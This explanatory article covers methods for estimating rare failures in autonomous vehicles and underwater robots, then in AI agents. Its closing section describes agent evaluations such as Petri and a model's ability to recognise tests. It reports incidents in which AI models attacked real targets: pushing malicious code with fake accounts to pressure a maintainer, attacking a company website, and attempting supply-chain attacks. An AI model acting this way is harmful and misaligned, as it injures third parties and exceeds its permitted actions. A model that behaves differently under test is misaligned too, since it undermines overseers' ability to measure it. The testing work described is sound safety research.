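The cross-entropy method moves the sampling distribution in stages towards the failures. In the one-region example, it starts with ordinary runs and takes the most extreme tenth, which have x above 1.28. It refits the bell curve to these runs, weighting each one to correct for the distribution it was drawn from, and samples again from the new curve. With enough runs per stage, the centre moves from 0 to about 1.76, 3.32, 4.80 and finally 4.95, which is close to the best position. Moss and colleagues used the same method to search for failures in flight software, but here the weights also give an estimate of the failure probability.

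A single bell curve can't fit two separate failure regions well, and may settle on one of them or spread over the safe conditions in between. Modern versions of the method fit a mixture of curves, but *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates still become more unstable when there are several regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents another way to adapt a mixture. It gave accurate estimates in numerical examples with failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and its advantage over two older methods grew as failures became rarer. These examples are mathematical functions, so they don't show that the method would find the failure regions of a learned detector.

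Splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose the car stops less than 12 m from the pedestrian in a tenth of ordinary runs, less than 8 m away in a tenth of those, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each level, the algorithm keeps the runs that got close enough and produces new ones by making small random changes to them. If the new runs were independent, a 10% error would take 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, instead of 100 million. In practice, the new runs resemble the ones they came from, so the estimate takes more runs than this.

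Like search algorithms, splitting can get stuck at a local minimum. If no near miss with an ordinary coat leads towards a coat with reflective strips, the algorithm may never test one.

Neural bridge sampling (Sinha and colleagues) replaces the hard limits between levels with gradual ones. It multiplies the natural probability of each run by e^(−β·m), where m is the margin by which the run passed, or zero if it failed. At β = 0, every run keeps its natural probability. For a run that passes by 2 metres, the factor is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 3, so raising β gradually shifts the sampling towards failures. The method also calculates which changes in the conditions would reduce the margin fastest. A neural network then reshapes the samples at each level towards a standard bell curve, so that successive levels overlap more and the ratio between them can be estimated better. The product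 of these ratios gives the failure probability.

Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on several simulated systems, giving each method the same number of simulator runs (50,000 to 100,000). The percentages below are typical errors relative to the true rate, over ten trials.

| System | True failures per million | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket with weaker results, landing in gusts | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
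| Rocket with stronger results | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Neural network driving a car up a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing network AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing network WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling performed best in every test, but both it and splitting did worse on the three learned controllers than on the conventionally controlled rockets. On the hill, splitting was even less accurate than plain sampling because the failure region had a very irregular shape. The figures for the racing networks also leave out any systematic error, since the researchers could do only 2 million plain runs to establish the true rates. The tests covered few systems, but they suggest that speed-ups measured on simple examples will be smaller on learned systems.

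The experiments also show why the failure rate is worth estimating. The two racing networks had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other. In the hill experiment, researchers had proved that the controller would succeed from a range of starting positions if the car began at rest, but a tiny random starting speed caused the 16 failures per million.

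If each simulation is slow, a surrogate model can help choose where to sample, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). However, the surrogate can still miss regions that no run has reached.

### Traffic and the curse of rarity

Traffic is much harder to sample than a single disturbance, because every nearby driver makes a new decision several times a second. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of every decision the tester altered, and this product can vary enormously. If each altered decision multiplies the average squared weight by 1.2, 50 such decisions multiply it by about 9,100, and the number of runs needed rises roughly in proportion. Most earlier uses of importance sampling therefore covered only short scenes with a few vehicles.

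A neural network might learn which decisions to alter, but the rarity of failures also makes learning difficult. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives this problem its name. A network estimates how to change its parameters by averaging over many samples. If only one sample in a million contains information about crashes, the others add noise that cancels out only over a very large number of samples. Liu and Feng proved that the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be with the informative samples alone. For one in ten million, it is at least ten million times as large, and so on.

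The proof assumes that informative and uninformative samples are equally noisy, which is roughly true early in training. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially, but this growth is in r, the number of zeros in the rarity, so the variance is proportional to 1/p, as is the number of runs needed in plain sampling. They suggest three remedies for driverless cars: training on more data about rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations, for example with roadside sensors.

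Dense reinforcement learning follows the first of these suggestions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to control the traffic around a tested car. At each moment, a separate measure estimates whether a crash could happen within about a second and which vehicle would be involved. In almost all moments, the estimate is that no crash could happen, so the traffic behaves naturally and the network doesn't learn from those moments. When the estimate is that a crash could happen, the network chooses the probability that the most dangerous vehicle will make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

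Suppose a driver naturally cuts in at such a moment once in 10,000 times, and the network raises this to once in ten. If the driver cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and otherwise by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. The network's reward is highest when the final weights of crashes vary as little as possible. For a 400 m drive on a two-lane motorway, training skipped 99.8% of time steps.

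On this motorway, crashes became about 20,000 times as common as in natural traffic. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100. The researchers also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the two estimates agreed within that precision, as did the breakdown by type of crash. This is unusually good evidence, because plain sampling usually takes too many tests to be used as a check. For drives of 25 km, the speed-up was about 940.

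Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks, with virtual traffic around it. They needed only 156 and 117 tests, about 100,000 times fewer than they calculated plain testing would take. These results are weaker evidence than the simulation results. To keep the number of tests manageable, the researchers used a simplified model of natural traffic, so the crash rates don't describe real roads. Nobody could check the rates with plain testing either, because that would take more than 20 million tests.

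The missed-region problem also occurred in their experiments. The network underestimated the crash rate when it was trained on traffic that it controlled itself. If it stopped making a move that would have caused crashes, it never collected the data needed to correct the mistake. The researchers fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging rule that made the hostile move 1% of the time and otherwise followed natural behaviour.

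### What the error bar leaves out

The error bar on an estimate covers only random sampling error, and the usual error bar is reliable only when there are many runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a method with guarantees that hold for a limited number of runs. This is an improvement, but three larger sources of error remain.

The estimate depends on how often the tester assumes each condition occurs. In the one-region example, if the real disturbance has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, failures are almost eight times as common. If one pedestrian in 1,000 wears reflective strips and the tester assumed one in 10,000, the estimated rate of those failures is ten times too low. Sinha and colleagues treat the frequencies as known, and warn that differences between the assumed and real frequencies could lead to overconfidence.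 IDA objects to statistical sampling because testers of military systems are unlikely to know these frequencies, and the same objection applies to importance sampling. But the tester can often reweight the same runs to see how the estimate changes under other assumptions.

For driving, researchers can calibrate the frequencies against crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with simulated drivers who behave like those in recorded traffic, then gives each a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. A driver who overlooks a vehicle may cut in dangerously or run a red light. The researchers compare the resulting mix of crash types with real statistics, scale the probability of each kind of human error up or down by at most a factor of two, and repeat until the two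 mixes roughly match. This is much better than guessing, but different combinations of errors can produce the same crash totals, so a match does not prove that the simulated drivers make the same mistakes as real drivers in the same situations.

The simulator's fidelity matters just as much. If failures really begin at 4.5 and the simulator puts the limit at 4.75, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 3.3. This 5% error in the limit has a large effect because the probability falls so steeply, though it would hardly affect an ordinary test. Reweighting can't correct the error because the runs themselves have the wrong results.

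The last requirement is to find every important failure region, which is especially difficult for learned systems. Liu and colleagues decide which vehicle is dangerous by estimating the chance of a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the tested car. This works when the car gets into trouble in the same situations as a person would. If the car's detector fails in a situation that a human driver would handle easily, the method rates the situation as safe and leaves the traffic unchanged, so the failure turns up no more often than in plain sampling. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The same problem affects estimates of rare language-model outputs, where *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage.

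Testers can reduce the risk by running several different searches, including adaptive stress testing, then sampling around every kind of failure they find. They can also add a batch of plain runs. If n of these produce no failure outside the known regions, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the combined probability of everything missed, at least for the simulator and frequencies they used. A million plain runs would give a limit of three in a million. A limit of one in 100 million would take 300 million runs, and importance sampling was supposed to avoid the need for so many.

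## How are simulators, coverage, search and live tests combined in one campaign?

A simulator can run hundreds of thousands of tests in the time a test range needs for a few dozen. Campaign planners have to decide which conditions to vary, which simulator should run each test, and which few tests to repeat with the real machine. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help US military test ranges make these decisions. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) explained that the ranges could run very few live tests of increasingly complex vehicles. RAPT's developers used it on an unmanned underwater vehicle, starting with an automated search and ending with sea trials.

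Testers can run RAPT without access to the internals of the system under test, so they could use it on a learned system. However, the vehicle in these trials followed hand-written rules, so the trials show how to organise a campaign but are only indirect evidence about learned systems.

### Searching for the edge of a failure

RAPT searches for performance boundaries, which are places where a small change in the conditions changes the outcome. For example, the car travelling at 15 m/s with a delay of 0.5 s stops after 23.6 m, so it hits a pedestrian who steps out 23 m ahead and misses one who steps out 24 m ahead. Running these two tests, called a boundary pair, live shows whether the simulated boundary is in the right place. Testers would learn little from a live test at 60 m, which would almost certainly pass, or one at 10 m, which would certainly fail.

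*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes the campaign in detail. Testers begin by choosing the variables and the scores. In the main simulated mission, the vehicle had to survey three areas in a set order and surface in a fourth to transmit data within a time window. It also had to avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and get home before it ran out of power. The 18 variables included the positions of the obstacles and the start time, which determined the tide. RAPT scored each run on whether the vehicle completed the mission and whether it stayed safe, which gives four possible outcomes and six kinds of boundary between them.

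The next step is adaptive sampling, in which RAPT fits a surrogate model to the results of a first batch of runs and uses it to choose the next batch. It favours places where neighbouring runs had different outcomes, but also places far from any earlier run, so that it doesn't use all its runs on the first boundary it finds. An early version used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the slope of the scores and the uncertainty. This became too slow with many variables and runs, so the developers switched to a simpler model based on each point's nearest neighbours.

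They also made RAPT estimate how much each variable matters and give less weight to those with little effect. Mullins tested this on a mathematical function with three relevant variables and up to ten irrelevant ones. Without the weighting, adding irrelevant variables reduced the share of tests that landed near a boundary by about 90%, and the search did no better than evenly spread tests. With the weighting, the share fell by about 15%. Testers therefore lose less by including a variable, such as clothing, that they only suspect matters.

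When the runs are finished, RAPT looks for the boundaries between outcomes. It groups the runs by outcome, then finds each run's nearest neighbour in a different group. If the two runs are close enough, they become a boundary pair. A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring pairs, so the tester gets a list of separate boundaries instead of thousands of pairs.

In one pair of tests, the vehicle failed to find a way around a barrier and headed for the transmission area instead. One test had a shorter time window, so the vehicle gave up on the barrier sooner and had enough fuel left to complete the mission. But it then got stuck between the barriers and the no-go area, and when its fuel ran low it cut through the no-go area to get home. A tester would be unlikely to guess that a shorter time window could make the vehicle both complete its mission and break a safety rule.

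Mullins compared RAPT with Sobol sampling, which spreads tests evenly over the space of conditions. Each method had a million runs, of which about 850,000 were valid with Sobol sampling and 883,000 with RAPT. RAPT found 20% fewer pairs of tests on the most common kind of boundary but at least 50% more on each of the others, so it was much better at finding rare changes in outcome. However, the two tests in a pair were only 4% to 8% closer together than with Sobol sampling.

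The true boundaries of this mission are unknown, so the comparison can't show how many RAPT missed. On a mathematical function with three variables and known boundaries, RAPT's search took 12,100 tests to cover 90% of the boundaries, compared with 26,200 for Sobol sampling. On a similar function with two variables, it took 500 tests, compared with 1,100. RAPT's search needed roughly half as many tests in both cases, but adding one variable multiplied the number of tests by more than 20 for both methods.

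### When the same test gives different results

The first version of RAPT assumed that a repeated test always gives the same result, but at sea, currents fluctuate and the vehicle's estimate of its own position drifts. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added both effects to the simulator and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. They varied the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area. In one scenario, three runs ended differently: one succeeded completely, one stayed safe but failed the mission, and one completed the mission but broke a safety rule.

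Noise turns a sharp boundary into a band where either outcome is possible. In many of these scenarios, the vehicle took almost the same route every time and sometimes clipped the no-go area. Testers were more interested in scenarios where its decisions changed. In one, tiny errors in the position estimate determined whether the vehicle turned for home early or carried on, and half the runs ended in a collision on the way back. This boundary did not show up in the mission's pass/fail score, but the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area jumped there.

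The developers therefore changed RAPT to group runs by continuous measures, such as distance, as well as by pass or fail. When they then increased the simulated drift to 1 m/s, boundaries based on pass or fail separated the outcomes no better than chance, while those based on distance separated them as well as before.

The researchers compared RAPT with Sobol sampling on mathematical functions with similar noise, because they knew where the true boundaries were. The probability of a wrong outcome was 50% at a boundary and fell on both sides along a bell curve of width σ. At low noise, RAPT put far more of its tests near the boundaries. Its advantage shrank as σ grew and disappeared at σ = 0.35, when the noisy bands around the boundaries overlapped so much that any outcome was possible almost anywhere. RAPT then spread its tests as evenly as Sobol sampling, which is sensible when there is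 no pattern to follow. The researchers did not measure σ for the vehicle simulation itself.

Mullins also tried a different kind of noise, in which any test could randomly give the wrong outcome. RAPT's performance fell steeply as the error rate rose from 0 to 10%, though it still beat Sobol sampling. The search treats every odd result as a possible boundary and runs more tests around it. These extra tests could be useful with a learned detector, because an isolated failure may belong to a small failure region. Repeating the original test a few times would help show whether the failure was real or noise.

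### Five pairs of tests at sea

The sea trials took place in November 2017 at the US Navy's test range in Keyport, Washington. The vehicle was an Iver2, about 1.5 m long and 27 kg. The testers moved the parts of the mission closer together so that each run took less than half an hour, and reduced the number of variables to 13. About 123,000 simulated runs were valid. There was time for only 24 runs at sea, so the testers chose five boundary pairs and planned to run each test twice.

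Before the trials, the testers simulated another 2,000 slightly altered versions of each chosen test. Most of the tests were much closer to a boundary than the main search had indicated, and three of the five pairs were near boundaries that it had missed. In two of those pairs, a small error in the simulator could put both tests on the same side of the boundary, so the testers prepared versions of these pairs with the tests farther apart.

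They soon needed them, because the simulator's tide data had almost no relationship to the real currents and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulated speed.

| Change in behaviour that the pair tests | Result at sea |
|---|---|
| Vehicle enters or avoids a no-go area near the first waypoint | As predicted |
| Vehicle abandons or tries to reach the second waypoint | Change as predicted, rest of the route different |
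| Vehicle finishes its survey or breaks off early to transmit | Confirmed only after testers adjusted the tests |
| Vehicle resumes its survey after transmitting or goes home | Confirmed only after testers adjusted the tests, with an earlier return than predicted |
| Vehicle transmits early and has enough power to finish, or runs short | As predicted, with one run of each test because of bad weather |

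All five changes in behaviour occurred in the real vehicle, so Mullins reasonably counts the trials as a success. For two of the pairs, however, the simulator had put the boundary in the wrong place, and the trials confirmed only that it existed. The testers had also picked boundaries they expected to be easy to reproduce and left out some that involved unpredictable software faults, so the results probably overstate how well an average boundary would carry over from the simulator to the sea.

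The trials did not test perception. The Iver2 had no sonar for detecting obstacles, and the testers could not put large obstacles in the water at the range. They used no-go areas instead, and a simulated sonar supplied the locations to the vehicle. If a system used a learned detector, trials like these would leave out the component most likely to fail.

All the live tests were close to a boundary that RAPT had found, so they were unlikely to reveal failures in conditions where the simulator wrongly predicted a pass. A campaign could reserve a few live runs for conditions chosen at random from those predicted to pass. Five such runs might expose a large error in the simulator, but if none failed, they would show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 45%, with 95% confidence.

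The Navy planned to use RAPT for further underwater tests at Keyport. The trade magazine UST Media reports that testers have also used it to check whether uncrewed surface vessels comply with collision regulations.

### Carrying failures from a cheap simulator to a realistic one

RAPT's search used one simulator throughout. If a realistic simulator takes minutes per run, testers may prefer to search in a faster, less realistic one and use the realistic one only to check and refine what they find. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used adaptive stress testing to find a collision in the faster simulator. Their method then adapts the disturbances that caused it, because the same disturbances may not cause a collision in the realistic simulator, where the timing or the sensor noise is slightly different.

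It does this with the backward algorithm, which works from the end of the failure to its beginning:

1. Replay the sequence of disturbances in the realistic simulator and save the situation at each step.
2. Start near the end, ten steps before the last one, and train the search agent to cause a collision from there.
3. When it succeeds, move the starting point four steps earlier and train again.
4. Continue until the agent can cause a collision from the beginning of the run.

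Each stage is fairly easy because the agent has already learned to cause a collision from a later point. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision, the method discards the failure as an artefact of the low-fidelity simulator. It discards many false failures early, while the runs are still short.

The researchers tried this on the car at a crosswalk from their earlier work. The car follows a fixed driving formula. In the table, "alone" means a search run entirely in the realistic simulator.

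| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Realistic steps, alone | Realistic steps, after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s) | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 |
| Precision (values rounded to one decimal place) | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 |
| Tracking (no filter to smooth noisy measurements) | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 |
| Perception (no simulated lidar) | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 |

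Transfer reduced the number of realistic steps by 56% to 95%. Whether it also saves time depends on how much faster the low-fidelity steps are. In the tracking case, 112,000 low-fidelity steps saved 26,200 realistic ones, so transfer saves time only if a realistic step takes more than about 4.3 times as long as a low-fidelity one. That seems likely for a simulator that renders camera images. The method also found a collision in NVIDIA's DriveSim in 4,060 steps and ten hours, but there was no search without transfer for comparison.

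In the first three cases, Koren and colleagues also let the agent start with what it had learned in the less realistic simulator. This further reduced the number of steps needed in the realistic simulator, to 2,750 in the tracking case. In other attempts, an agent that started this way found no failures, while one that started from scratch did find some. The researchers suggest first trying the faster version, which reuses the earlier learning.

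The main weakness is that the method begins with failures in the low-fidelity simulator. The researchers hope that most realistic failures also occur there, but acknowledge that some may have no close equivalent, and that the method could make those harder to find. For example, a simulator without a detector cannot produce a late detection caused by an unusual coat, so the method would have no such failure to start from.

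### Choosing a simulator for each test

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses two simulators during the same search. It trains a classifier to predict whether they will give the same verdict on a scenario, which should be easier than predicting how the car will behave.

To train the classifier, the researchers ran 592 scenarios in both a fast simulator and a realistic one, and labelled each scenario by whether the two results agreed. An evolutionary search then generated new scenarios. If the classifier gave a scenario more than an 80% probability of agreement, the program ran it in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the realistic one. The search used the results from both to choose the next scenarios. At the end, the researchers took the failures found in the fast simulator, reran them in the realistic one, and counted only those that recurred.

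The tests covered two driving systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian in one scenario and react to a car cutting in front of it in another, while FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

These agreement rates greatly overstate how well the less realistic simulators performed. Almost all the agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The less realistic simulators detected somewhere between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures that occurred in the realistic ones. If 80 of 100 scenarios pass in a realistic simulator, a less realistic one that passes everything will agree on those 80 and miss all 20 failures.

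The researchers compared four methods with equal time budgets and repeated each search six times. The surrogate method follows Aliashrafi Jodat and skips simulations whose result seems certain.

| Average failures per search | Cheap only | Realistic only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Autoware Mini, car cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
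| FrenetiX, lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| Average | 7.6 | 73.7 | 96.1 | 156.0 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the realistic simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. It also found more kinds of failure in all three scenarios. In the pedestrian scenario, its failures covered 94% of the groups the researchers identified, compared with 60% for the realistic simulator alone. But SimFusion's failures were less evenly spread across the groups, so a tester would have to look through many similar failures to find the rare ones.

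For FrenetiX, SimFusion found only 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random instead of using the classifier. This implies that random choice found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the realistic simulator alone. These figures suggest that most of the gains come from simply mixing the simulators, although the researchers attribute them to learning where realism is needed. Faster tests don't fully explain the gains either. In the cutting-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the realistic simulator did alone, yet found 38% more failures. This may be because results from a second simulator lead the search to different parts of the space.

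Collecting the paired runs to train the classifier took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, while a single search took three hours or less. With that time spread over six searches, the average time per failure rose from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the 99 seconds for the surrogate method. For a single search, it would probably be better to spend the time on more testing.

SimFusion's more serious problem is that it misses failures. The researchers sampled tests that had run only in the faster simulator and passed, then ran them in the realistic one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. These error rates are acceptable in a search for failures, but testers can't use passes from the faster simulator as evidence of safety. Raising the 80% threshold would send more scenarios to the realistic simulator and miss fewer failures, but it would save less time.

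### Estimating a failure rate with two simulators

Testers can also combine two simulators to estimate a failure rate. They run many scenarios in the cheap simulator and use a smaller number of paired runs to correct the result:

p ≈ c + (b − a)/n,

where c is the failure rate in the cheap simulator, n is the number of scenarios run in both, a is the number that fail only in the cheap simulator, and b is the number that fail only in the realistic one. Suppose 10% of 100,000 cheap runs fail, and of 1,000 paired scenarios, 10 fail only in the cheap simulator and 30 only in the realistic one. The corrected rate is 12%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The 1,000 realistic runs alone would give a standard error of about 1.0.

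Suppose the two simulators disagree as often as they did for Autoware Mini, on about a fifth of the scenarios. If 90 scenarios fail only in the low-fidelity simulator and 110 only in the realistic one, the estimate is still 12%, but its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The tester would do better to ignore the 100,000 low-fidelity runs. The formula works only if testers choose the scenarios at random, so they can't apply it to runs chosen by a search such as SimFusion's.

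### What authorities ask for

The US Department of Defense suggests in its February guidebook that testers use a series of increasingly realistic simulators, checked by live tests. It also recommends, in its guidebook on autonomous systems, that testers break the mission and the system into parts, test repeatedly and combine the evidence.

Combining the evidence is difficult when different organisations produce it. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that contractors, development testers and operational testers have different aims and test at different levels of realism. The contractor's data are often proprietary, and the military may have sensitive data it can't give the contractor. They propose that contractors at least share summaries. In their example, a program finds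 people and vehicles in drone video, and a map of its errors shows that most occur near the edges of the picture. Government testers could use such a map to choose live tests without seeing the training data.

The article also proposes that developers document the fidelity of every model and test, and that testers measure how results at one level relate to those at another. The proposals are sensible, but the article reports no experiment showing that they reduce the number of tests needed or reveal more failures.

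Guidelines from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations also combine several kinds of evidence. Simulation covers many scenarios, track tests examine selected ones with the real car, and road tests show how the car handles real traffic. The guidelines add an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring of cars in service. The Forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a global regulation for automated driving that builds on this approach.

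The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers who use simulations as evidence to show that those simulations are credible. They must address what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its software and data are sound, whether its users have the necessary skills, and whether it suits its purpose.

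These are the right questions, but the answer on accuracy depends on what the manufacturer measures. Agreement on 78.5% of scenarios might sound acceptable to an approval authority that did not know how few of the failures the low-fidelity simulator had detected. Two measures would be more useful: the share of track failures that also occur in the simulator, and the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Both require live tests of scenarios that fail in simulation and of scenarios that pass. The sea trials at Keyport provided some evidence on the first measure but very little on the second, because the testers ran live tests only on scenarios close to a predicted boundary.

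## Do these methods work for language models and AI agents?

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to send email, run programs or browse the web. Testers run both in simulators and search for failures, much as they do with cars, but they have to change the methods somewhat. An operating condition can be any text that someone might write, so there is no natural list of variables like speed and distance. Few failures are as easy to recognise as a collision, so the test oracle is often another language model. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

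### An office made of text

An agent perceives most of its surroundings as text, so another language model can simulate them. An early example was ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). When the tested agent called a tool, such as a banking program, GPT-4 wrote the tool's reply, so researchers could test the agent without building the tool or risking real money.

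Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, also simulates the user. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used it to assess every one of them since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A run might go like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, such as "see whether an office assistant exceeds its permissions when it can't finish a task".
2. A language model called the auditor invents a company and writes the assistant's instructions and list of tools.
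3. The auditor, playing the user, asks the assistant to send yesterday's sales figures to a client before noon.
4. The assistant tries to open the file. The auditor, now playing the file system, refuses access, but a later search turns up a note with a colleague's password.
5. The assistant either asks the user what to do or logs in as the colleague, and the auditor continues the story from there.
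6. Another language model, the judge, scores the transcript for several kinds of misbehaviour, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

Petri's tests are closed-loop, because the assistant's actions change what it reads next. In a pilot, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions to test 14 models. The latest version, Petri 3.0, also works with Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*. A tester might use Petri to discover that an assistant sometimes uses other people's passwords, then use Bloom to study when it does so.

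These simulators have their own fidelity problems. The auditor may describe a file as having 40 rows and later show it with 400, or leave a password where no real company would. It may also simulate an office consistently but omit an odd detail that would cause a failure in a real one.

### Checking the judge

Ruan and colleagues had people review the failures that ToolEmu reported, and the reviewers judged that 68.8% were valid and could happen in reality. That rate is good enough for a search, because people can read the reported failures and discard the invalid ones.

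An automated judge is not accurate enough to estimate how often rare failures happen. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. About ten of every 11 flags are then false, and the estimated failure rate is about 11 times the true rate. People can correct this by reading the flagged transcripts, but to find failures that the judge missed, they also have to read a random sample of the transcripts that passed.

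### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily a model can distinguish Petri transcripts from real ones. The model sees one of each, and the realism win rate is how often it picks the Petri transcript as the real one. A rate of 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

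In audits for reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task properly, the model mistook the audit transcript for the real one only 4.6% of the time on average. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, which suggests that the earlier results were not just a product of unrealistic tests. But the model still picked the real transcript about two-thirds of the time, so the experiment can't show how models would behave in a test they could not recognise.

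Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to keep models from recognizing that they are being tested. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that is meant to serve the same purpose. It runs the tested model with its actual system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

An agent can also look for clues about who is testing it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the testers' countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, according to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

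Testers often count how many times a model mentions being tested. This count is only a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

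### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a security exercise. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

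AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real person unrelated to the exercise did not lower the attack rate. The belief that its targets were simulated therefore seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the attacks.

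The replays are useful evidence about simulation because they reproduced a failure that had already happened live. But the researchers knew which failure they were trying to reproduce, so the replays don't show that a simulation designed before July would have included a maintainer whom the model could pressure.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The attack rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs it believes are real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured attack rate is 4%, the same as for a model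 that never recognises a test and attacks in 4% of all runs. In real use, the first model would attack five times as often as the second.

As Mythos 5 shows, a model can also behave badly when it believes it is in a simulation. Such cases still matter because the belief may be wrong. In other tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four of those runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

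These incidents have made live tests harder to justify. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. Testers therefore have to rely more on simulation and have fewer live results to check it against.

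Simulated results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, because a model can behave better than others in ordinary tasks and worse in a situation that those tasks rarely include. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through 54,218 simulated tasks and recorded 34 serious flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for its model Sol. But when UK AISI simulated opportunities for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use, Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

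### Rare answers to the same prompt

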